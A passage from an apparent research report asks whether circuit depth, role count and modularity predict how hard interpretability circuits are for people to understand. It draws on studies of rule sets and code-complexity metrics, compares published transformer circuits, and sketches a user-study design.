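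The experiment can't separate the effect of new concepts from the effect of extra steps. Participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer, so more concepts also meant more steps, whereas they could skip most of the lines in a long rule set. The result therefore isn't clear evidence for counting roles, even though a role is also a new idea that the reader has to learn.

The comparison between named and written-out concepts is closer to a test of depth. Both versions have the same logic, but naming a concept adds an intermediate step, because people go from the facts to the concept and then from the concept to the answer. Lage and colleagues expected names to help, but people were 8 to 13 seconds slower with them. The definitions added three lines on average, which at about a second per line accounts for only three or four seconds of the delay. Lage and colleagues suggest that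 the definitions may also have made the rules harder to scan.

A name can help if the reader already knows what it means. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made a logic program faster to simulate. Lage and colleagues also note that "CIAFBINSA" is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Grouping an attribution graph's features into a "Texas" supernode probably saves the reader effort for the same reason. A role such as S-inhibition is more like the invented concepts in the experiment, because a newcomer has to learn it before it saves any time.

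None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants that accuracy mattered more than speed, and they think this is why difficulty showed up as slower responses rather than more errors. In their pilot studies, asking people to hurry led to many more errors. Accuracy did vary with the type of question, and in the experiment on length, the odds of a right answer were about 75% to 80% lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions. A reader who can predict what a circuit does may therefore still struggle to predict what happens when part of it is missing.

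The difficulty ratings mostly rose with the response times. This is weak evidence that people can judge how hard an explanation is, because the participants earned a fixed amount per task and so had a reason to prefer quick tasks.

### Relations that people have to consider together

In the rule experiments, participants could work through one condition at a time. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Graeme Halford and colleagues, used problems about statistical interactions, which people can't easily split up in this way. If a drug helps older patients more than younger ones, drug and age interact. If that difference is larger for women than for men, drug, age and sex have a three-way interaction, and a correct description of it must include all three.

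Halford and colleagues gave 30 participants problems that combined bar graphs with an incomplete description, which they had to complete to match the graphs (University of Queensland, 2005). The participants were academics and graduate students who had experience with this kind of data. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and performance on a five-way interaction was no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process at most about four variables together. They tested only one small group on one kind of problem, so the limit might be different for circuits.

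None of the three structural measures captures this type of difficulty. Suppose a node is active when an odd number of its five inputs are active. The effect of each input depends on the other four, which makes this a five-way interaction, but the circuit has one node, one role and a depth of 1. A chain of four nodes can compute the same function. The first checks whether exactly one of two inputs is active, and each later node does the same with the previous result and one new input. The chain has a depth of 4, but a reader only has to consider two values at a time.

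This difficulty seems to depend on how many of a node's inputs the reader has to consider jointly to work out the effect of any one of them. The total number of inputs isn't a good measure. For example, a node that is active only when all five of its inputs are active is easy to understand, because a single sentence describes it.

### Depth on the page

A circuit's layout can also affect how easy it is to trace. In the simplified indirect-object circuit, two parallel chains of heads run from input to output, and a duplicate-token head feeds both. Drawing the duplicate-token head between the chains avoids crossing edges. If we draw it above them, its straight edge to the lower chain crosses the upper one, and a reader tracing either path could follow the wrong edge from there.

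Two drawings of the same graph have the same depth, roles and modularity. A long chain that runs straight across the page might be easier to follow than a short one that doubles back through a crowded area. If people in an experiment find one circuit harder to follow than another, the cause could therefore be layout instead of structure.

### Branches and nesting in programs

Software engineers have tried for decades to measure how complicated a program is. One of their best-known measures is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a program. If we draw the program as a graph whose N nodes are blocks of instructions and whose E edges are the possible moves between them, the score is

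E − N + 2

A program might check whether it is raining, take an umbrella if so, and then leave the house. It has three nodes (check, take umbrella, leave) and three edges, because the check can lead to either of the other two, and taking the umbrella leads to leaving. Its cyclomatic complexity is 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. Each further yes-or-no decision adds 1.

Cyclomatic complexity ignores how the decisions fit together. The company SonarSource therefore introduced a measure called cognitive complexity, which gives each decision or loop a weight of 1 plus the number of others that contain it. It also adds points for complicated logical conditions. Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure as a Predictor*, illustrate the difference with programs that each contain one decision and two loops:

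| Arrangement | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Each inside the previous one | 4 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

Nesting resembles composition depth, since a reader has to remember the outer conditions to understand the inner instructions, but the two are different. A program with ten instructions that each use the previous one's result has no nesting, although its longest chain has ten steps.

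Cyclomatic complexity doesn't correspond to any of the three structural measures. Applying its formula to the simplified indirect-object circuit, which has 13 edges and 11 nodes including the input and output, gives 4, the number of separate routes from input to output. But a program takes only one route per run, while all the routes in a circuit are active together and their effects add up or cancel out.

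### How well do the metrics predict understanding?

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, tested 121 metrics on 50 sections of Java code from ten real systems. Most of the metrics describe the code itself, and the others describe its documentation or the reader's experience. The 63 participants included 38 bachelor's students and 13 professional developers. Each tried to understand up to eight sections and could look at related code or search the web. Those who said they understood a section then answered three questions about it.

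No metric was a good predictor of how often people answered correctly or how long they took. Scalabrino and colleagues measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how often two quantities rank a pair of items in the same order. The strongest correlation between any metric and the share of right answers was −0.16, and only one metric had a correlation above 0.1 with time. Combining metrics improved the correlation with right answers to 0.37, but the best predictions of time were still wrong by almost two minutes on average, when the average time was about two and a half minutes.

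The study's design may have made the metrics look worse than they are. Scalabrino and colleagues chose code of 30 to 70 lines to avoid trivial or overwhelming examples, and a metric that grows with length has less variation to predict when lengths are similar. The readers also differed a lot, with scores varying slightly more between people who read the same code than between sections that the same person read.

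Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) got more encouraging results in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code*, which combined ten experiments, including the one by Scalabrino and colleagues. The experiments covered 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with cognitive complexity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
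| Time | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

Code with a higher score usually took longer to understand, and people rated it as harder, but they made only slightly more mistakes. As in the rule experiments, readers may have compensated for difficulty by taking more time.

The correlation of 0.54 isn't directly comparable with the correlations Scalabrino and colleagues found. Muñoz Barón and colleagues used a different scale, on which a τ of 0.16 would be about 0.25. They also averaged over all the readers of each piece of code, which removes most of the differences between people. Cognitive complexity is therefore better at predicting which code takes people longer on average than at predicting how a particular reader will do. Nearly all the code was fairly simple, so these correlations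 might not hold for complicated programs.

### Does structure add anything to length?

Longer programs tend to have more decisions and deeper nesting, so a structural metric could predict time just because it correlates with length. Muñoz Barón and colleagues didn't test this. Lavazza and colleagues reused the first group's data and compared how well different metrics predicted each outcome.

In 20 of 29 comparisons, predictions from cognitive complexity and from the number of lines had negligibly different errors. Cognitive complexity did better in four of the other nine and worse in five. In the data from Scalabrino and colleagues, for instance, predictions of time were off by 50% of the average time using cognitive complexity and by 52% using lines.

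Two metrics can be equally accurate and still contain different information, so it is more useful to compare length alone with length and structure combined. Lavazza and colleagues report two such comparisons for time. In the data from Scalabrino and colleagues, adding cyclomatic and cognitive complexity to the number of lines reduced the error from 52% to 46%. In the largest set, with 126 short programs, it reduced the error from 32% to 30%. These combinations were the best of many that Lavazza and colleagues tried, so the true gains may be smaller. Structure seems to add a little to length, but even together they did not predict a program's difficulty accurately.

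Other work suggests that the newer metric largely repeats older ones. Lavazza (2021) found in *An empirical study of the correlation of cognitive complexity-related code measures* that a few traditional measures are enough to calculate a program's cognitive complexity fairly accurately. Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023) got an average prediction error of around 30% in *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*, and concluded that structural measures alone can't provide an acceptable model of understandability.

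Like measures of programs, measures of circuits could partly reflect size. A circuit with more nodes has room for a longer chain and more roles, and a looser pruning threshold can increase all three. A correlation between depth and difficulty would therefore mean little unless it also held among circuits with similar numbers of components.

### Tracing, explaining and feeling sure

How well a metric predicts understanding also depends on what the reader has to do. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study by Kasto and Whalley of first-year Java exam answers. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth were related to how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but not to how well they explained its purpose in plain English. The programs were short, and some questions may have tested mathematics as much as programming. Even so, we would expect this result if depth makes a computation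 laborious to trace without making its purpose harder to grasp, as in the sequential circuit for k-hop lookup.

People's sense of understanding is an unreliable substitute for either task. In the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues, participants claimed to understand the code in about 69% of cases. In nearly three in ten of those cases, they then got at most one of the three questions right. Lavazza and colleagues describe an experiment by Börstler and Paech in which comments changed how readable 104 students thought the code was, but not how accurately they filled in missing parts of it. Tidy circuit diagrams could also make readers think they understand a circuit better than they do.

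Brain imaging might eventually provide a measure that depends less on the task. In an experiment that Muñoz Barón and colleagues include, Peitek and colleagues scanned people's brains while they read 12 short Java programs, and used reduced activity in certain areas as a sign of concentration. People concentrated more on programs with a larger vocabulary or more data dependencies (places where one instruction uses a value from another), and less on programs with higher cyclomatic complexity. The number of lines had the weakest relation to concentration.

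Data dependencies are the part of a program most like a circuit's edges, so the result, if it held up, would support counting edges more than it would support any of the three structural measures. But 12 programs are too few to rely on, and Muñoz Barón and colleagues found an average correlation of zero between cognitive complexity and the same brain measurements.

### Parts that come with names

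Unlike the parts of a circuit, the parts of a program have names chosen by programmers. Lavazza and colleagues describe an experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues in which 72 professional developers looked for mistakes in code. The developers were 19% faster when variable names were full words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. Renaming a variable doesn't change a program's structure, so metrics based on structure would not capture this effect.

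Developers also seem to care more about names than structure. Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed five developers about what made code easy or hard to understand. All five mentioned the quality of the names and four mentioned comments, but only two mentioned nesting. One disliked the nested conditions in a piece of code, while another thought they were easy to follow because each condition was simple and the instructions inside were short.

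An attention head in a circuit is at first identified only by its layer and number, such as 9.6. Someone has to run experiments to find out what it does, in this case copy names, and may get the answer wrong, as probably happened with the "urgent medication reminders" label in ADAG. Experiments on programs are therefore a better guide to how hard it is to read a labelled circuit than to how hard it is to find the right labels.

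Even for labelled circuits, the experiments support some structural measures more than others. The rule experiments give the best evidence for counting roles or steps, because Lage and colleagues changed the structure deliberately instead of comparing existing examples. The evidence from programs is weaker, since nesting is only loosely related to composition depth and predicts little about difficulty beyond what length predicts. None of the experiments varied modularity. The closest result is that extra lines in a rule set slowed readers only a little, which suggests that parts they can ignore don't slow them much. A modular circuit would have this advantage only if the reader could tell which modules to ignore.

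## How do the measures compare with counts on circuits that people have worked out?

Rules and programs are only stand-ins for circuits. We can get more direct evidence by checking whether depth, roles and modularity rank circuits differently from a count of parts, using circuits that researchers have already explained. The smallest of these come from language models trained to have very few connections.

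### Models with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to nearly every channel of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

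They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double closing quote. For each task, they gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep the model's errors low with as few nodes as possible. A node that is switched off stays at its average value over the training data. They adjusted the size of each circuit until it reached a fixed loss, normally 0.15, so the circuits should be about equally complete.

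Gao and colleagues use a much finer unit than an attention head. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one channel of the residual stream at a point where a component reads from or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They measure interpretability mainly by the number of edges in a circuit, averaged across tasks. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well.

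Part of this difference may come from the counting method. The switches remove nodes but not individual edges. If a circuit keeps ten channels and ten neurons that read from them, a dense model has about 100 edges between them, even if most of the weights are negligible, while a sparse model might have a dozen. Also pruning the weak edges from the dense circuits would make the comparison fairer, and Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be ideal.

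Gao and colleagues also say that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability", and one of their experiments supports this. A node is easier to explain if all that matters is whether it is on or off, so they restricted every node in a circuit to two values and measured how much performance fell. With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser models had smaller circuits but generally lost more performance under this restriction, although the results were noisy. Making the circuits smaller may therefore have made their nodes harder to describe.

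### Closing quotes and counting brackets

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one MLP neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the quote, and the second's as its value, to copy the type of quote to the end of the string.

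The bracket-counting circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to all the tokens so far and averages a signal that is active on open brackets, so the average is higher inside nested lists. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query and responds only when the average passes a threshold. Its response makes the model write two brackets.

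Gao and colleagues call bracket counting the more complex task, yet they give its circuit only 7 nodes and 4 edges. The two tasks' counts follow different rules, so they are not clear evidence that counting ranks the tasks wrongly. The string diagram is complete, while the bracket diagram is a "simplified illustration". In their text, they describe three channels that feed the open-bracket signal, which would bring the total to about six edges. They also removed an attention layer that amplifies the average and an MLP that helps produce the answer, then rescaled two nodes to compensate. The omitted parts include 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

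The simplification also affects depth. The longest chain in the simplified bracket circuit has two heads, the same length as the string circuit's chain of one neuron and one head. With the omitted parts restored, the signal can pass through four components, an attention head in each of layers 2, 3 and 4 and then the MLP. Gao and colleagues describe two steps for strings and three for brackets, but only the bracket description counts reading the token embedding as a step.

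The third circuit tracks whether a variable contains a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type. A later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type to the end of the text. As in the induction circuit, the earlier head supplies the keys for the later one. The description covers seven attention channels, but Gao and colleagues are less sure that they have fully separated this circuit from the rest of the model.

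They also count the edges connecting a circuit's components to the rest of the network, and this count agrees better with their view of the tasks. The string circuit has 41 such edges, the variable-type circuit has 100, and the bracket circuit has 283, or 1,500 if its omitted parts are included. The count probably reflects how hard a circuit is to find more than how hard the finished diagram is to read.

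Understanding the bracket circuit also lets someone predict mistakes the model will make. Since the first head takes an average, an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one. Both predictions were correct, and the second also held for dense models of similar ability. Neither the number of nodes nor any of the structural measures would have led someone to expect these mistakes.

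Each of the three circuits took "roughly a researcher-day of work", including removing leftover nodes and checking the explanation with experiments. Because all three have the same rounded figure, we can't use it to determine which measure predicts effort best.

### Comparing years and completing docstrings

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose a number above 32. The score is the total probability of valid years minus the total probability of invalid ones. The full model scored 81.7%, and a circuit of seven attention heads and four MLPs scored 72.7%.

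The heads copy the start year to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then make later years more likely. The layer 8 MLP works mainly through the other three. A fuller version of the circuit has 18 components, because it adds four early MLPs and three early heads that supply information about the start year.

The longest chain runs through three early MLPs, one head and four late MLPs, so its depth is 8. But much of this chain is repetitive, since the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 both favour years after the start year. Many of the important paths are shorter. Corrupting the direct path from the layer 10 MLP to the output reduced performance by 56%, while corrupting its path through the next MLP reduced it by 16%.

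Treating each MLP as one node hides some complexity. No single neuron in the layer 10 MLP can compare two years, but its ten most important neurons together do so imperfectly. Giving each neuron its own node would greatly increase the node count without lengthening the chain, because the neurons in an MLP work in parallel.

The docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak found in 2023, comes from a four-layer model with no MLPs. It predicts the next argument name in a docstring, a description of a Python function that often lists the function's arguments in order. If the function takes "state, size, shape" and the docstring has already described "state" and "size", the model should predict "shape". Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used the circuit to test the ACDC search method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

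The edge list in *Docstring official*, a documentation page for the circuit-discovery library AutoCircuit, shows how the circuit works. One head handles information about "size" in two places. In the function's definition, the head passes this information through a second head to the position of "shape", where it affects the keys of the last two heads. In the docstring, the first head passes the information to the end of the text, where it affects the queries of the last two heads. These two heads match the two signals and copy "shape" to the output.

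The list has 24 edges, but Conmy and colleagues count 37, probably because they add an edge from each of the circuit's 13 separate query, key and value inputs to its head. They also report how several versions of the circuit perform. The logit difference below is positive when the model favours the right argument over a wrong one.

| Version | Edges | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
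| Eight heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 |
| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, optimised for logit difference | 98 | 0.32 |
| Circuit specified by hand | 37 | −1.6 |

The 37-edge circuit is a useful summary of the mechanism, but it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour, because on average it favours a wrong argument. A version that performs nearly as well as the model needs about 98 edges.

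### Ranking the circuits

The next table compares these circuits with the induction and indirect-object circuits. An asterisk marks a value calculated for this report from a published description. The longest chains are measured in heads, MLPs or single MLP neurons, and Q covers only connections between heads.

| Circuit | Unit counted | Count | Longest chain | Roles | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
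| Induction | Heads | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0* |
| Indirect-object | Heads | 26 | 4 | 7 | 0.12* |
| Greater-than | Heads and MLPs | 18* | 8* | 3* | – |
| Docstring | Heads | 6* | 4* | 5* | 0* |
| String-closing | Neurons and channels | 12 | 2* | 3* | – |
| Bracket-counting, simplified | Neurons and channels | 7 | 2* | 3* | – |
| Variable-type | Attention channels | 7 | 2* | 2* | – |

Q for the indirect-object circuit is calculated as if every head in a class feeds every head in the classes that class connects to. The best division found separates the previous-token and induction heads from the rest, but its Q is still low. The simplified version of this circuit had a Q of 0.37 because it consisted mostly of two separate chains. In the docstring circuit, no division of the heads has a higher Q than keeping them all in one group.

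Q would not be useful for the other circuits. In the greater-than circuit, the edges that help compute the heads' queries would make up more than half the total, so Conmy and colleagues included only some of them, and Q would depend heavily on that choice. The string circuit has 12 nodes but only 9 edges, fewer than the 11 needed to connect them all. When one component writes to a channel and another reads from it, Gao and colleagues count two nodes with no edge between them. This splits the graph into separate pieces, which would wrongly count as modules in Q.

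The counts in this table use too many different units to rank all seven circuits fairly. But Conmy and colleagues recorded three of the circuits in the same way, with separate query, key and value inputs for each head and one node for each MLP.

| Measure | Indirect-object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,041 | 262 | 37 |
| Heads | 26 | 10* | 6* |
| Longest chain, heads and MLPs | At least 22* | At least 9* | 4* |
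| Longest chain, heads only | 4 | 2* | 4* |
| Roles by regular equivalence | 5* | 10* | 5* |

The ranking by depth depends on whether we include MLPs. Conmy and colleagues connect every MLP to the heads of the indirect-object circuit, so a path can alternate between heads and MLPs through almost the whole model. With MLPs included, depth ranks the three circuits in the same order as edge count. If we count only heads, the greater-than circuit is the shallowest, although it has seven times as many edges as the docstring circuit.

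The number of roles depends just as much on the method. Regular equivalence gives the greater-than circuit ten roles if every early component feeds all seven later heads. It separates all four late MLPs because each receives input from a different set of components, even though some of them do nearly the same job. Grouping the components by what they do, as in the first table, gives three roles.

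The indirect-object circuit has 28 times as many edges as the docstring circuit, but both have five roles by regular equivalence. The two should be about equally hard to understand if readers learn a circuit one role at a time and someone has already labelled the heads, but the indirect-object circuit should be much harder if readers have to follow individual edges. We can't tell which is true from the table, because nobody has measured how difficult these circuits are for readers, and the 37-edge docstring circuit is much less faithful than the other two circuits.

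### Effort and user studies

Published work shows only roughly how much human effort a circuit takes. Conmy and colleagues report that one ACDC search on the indirect-object task took 8 minutes on a single graphics processor and found nine heads. That time covers only the computation, and someone still has to work out what the heads do. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) aims to reduce the human labour of labelling supernodes, but showing a reduction requires comparing how long people take with and without the method.

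Two searches of a preprint archive found no user study of circuits or attribution graphs. The searches didn't cover journals or the wider web, so a study may exist elsewhere.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) describes the closest available design, though for a different kind of network. Its questionnaire is about a small convolutional network that classifies sequences of five student actions. Participants see the patterns in the network's filters and predict how it will classify a new sequence. They also choose which single change to the input would reverse its answer, and rate how confident they are. The same format would suit circuits, with questions about ablated nodes in place of some questions about changed inputs.

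Such a study could fail because the task is too hard for everyone. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and watch how a model's predictions and explanations changed. Their predictions for new examples were still only slightly better than guessing, and the explanations didn't help, even for simple linear models. If readers of circuits also did little better than chance, the study couldn't show which circuits were harder.

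### Designing a direct test

A direct test needs pairs of circuits that have the same number of nodes and edges but differ in one structural measure. Artificial circuits are the best place to start, because an experimenter can control their structure exactly.

Circuits with the same counts can differ in depth. Suppose a circuit finds the largest of eight positive numbers, and each node outputs the larger of two numbers. The circuit needs seven nodes, which can form a chain or a tree. In the chain, each later node compares the previous result with one new number. In the tree, the nodes compare the numbers in pairs, then compare the results in pairs until one number is left. The chain has a depth of 7 and the tree a depth of 3. Both have one role, the same number of edges, and a best Q of 0.32 for the connections between their nodes.

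For roles, the experimenter could keep the tree and change what its seven nodes do. In one version, all the nodes perform the same operation. In the other, some output the larger number, some the smaller, some the sum and some the difference. Some operations may be harder than others, so the operation used in the first version should vary from reader to reader.

Modularity could be tested on circuits with three layers of four nodes, where each node in the second and third layers takes input from two nodes in the layer before. If the nodes form two separate halves, the highest modularity score (Q) is 0.5. If the second layer's outputs instead cross between the halves, the highest Q falls to 0.29. Both versions have 12 nodes, 16 edges and a depth of 3.

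| Measure tested | Version A | Version B | Same in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Chain, depth 7 | Tree, depth 3 | 7 nodes, 1 role, Q of 0.32 |
| Roles | 1 operation | 4 operations | 7 nodes, depth 3, Q of 0.32 |
| Modularity | Q of 0.5 | Q of 0.29 | 12 nodes, depth 3, same operations |

Readers would study a circuit and then predict its output on new inputs, both normally and with one node fixed at zero. The ablation questions need to be matched across each pair of circuits too. The average node depends on five of the eight numbers in the chain and about 3.4 in the tree, so ablating a random node usually affects more inputs in the chain. Both circuits have nodes that depend on two, four and eight numbers, so the experimenter can ask about those. In the modularity pair, a final node depends on two first-layer nodes in one version and four in the other. By asking questions that require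 tracing the same number of nodes in both versions, the experimenter could test whether modules help in ways other than reducing the number of nodes to trace.

Each reader should see only one circuit from a pair, since solving the first would make the second easier. The experimenter should draw every circuit in several layouts so one unusually clear diagram doesn't skew the results. Another group should see example inputs and outputs without the diagram. If they predict just as well, the questions don't require understanding the circuit.

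Time and accuracy should be separate outcomes. One condition should have a short time limit, because readers without one may slow down instead of making errors, as in the rule experiments by Lage and colleagues. Fewer than half of the recruits in those experiments qualified for analysis, so a similar study that needs 200 usable participants should recruit about 500.

To check whether structure adds anything to a count, the experiment also needs circuits of different sizes, such as trees and chains with 7, 15 and 31 nodes. The researchers would first predict time and errors from the numbers of nodes and edges alone, allowing for differences between readers. They would then add depth, roles and Q, and compare the two sets of predictions on circuits left out of the fitting, because a model with more measures can fit the original circuits better by chance.

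The next stage should use circuits from trained models. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* provides a promising pair. A model with one layer of two heads and a model with two layers of one head each performed comparably on a symbolic version of the indirect-object task. Both models have two heads, but the heads can act in sequence only in the two-layer model. The pair isn't perfectly matched, because the heads also do different jobs in the two models.

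For trained circuits, the correct answers should come from ablating the model itself. A reader who understands the indirect-object diagram perfectly might still expect GPT-2 small to fail without its three name movers, but other heads compensate. The experiment should therefore also score answers against the diagram. Comparing the two scores would distinguish circuits that are hard to read from those that leave out something important.
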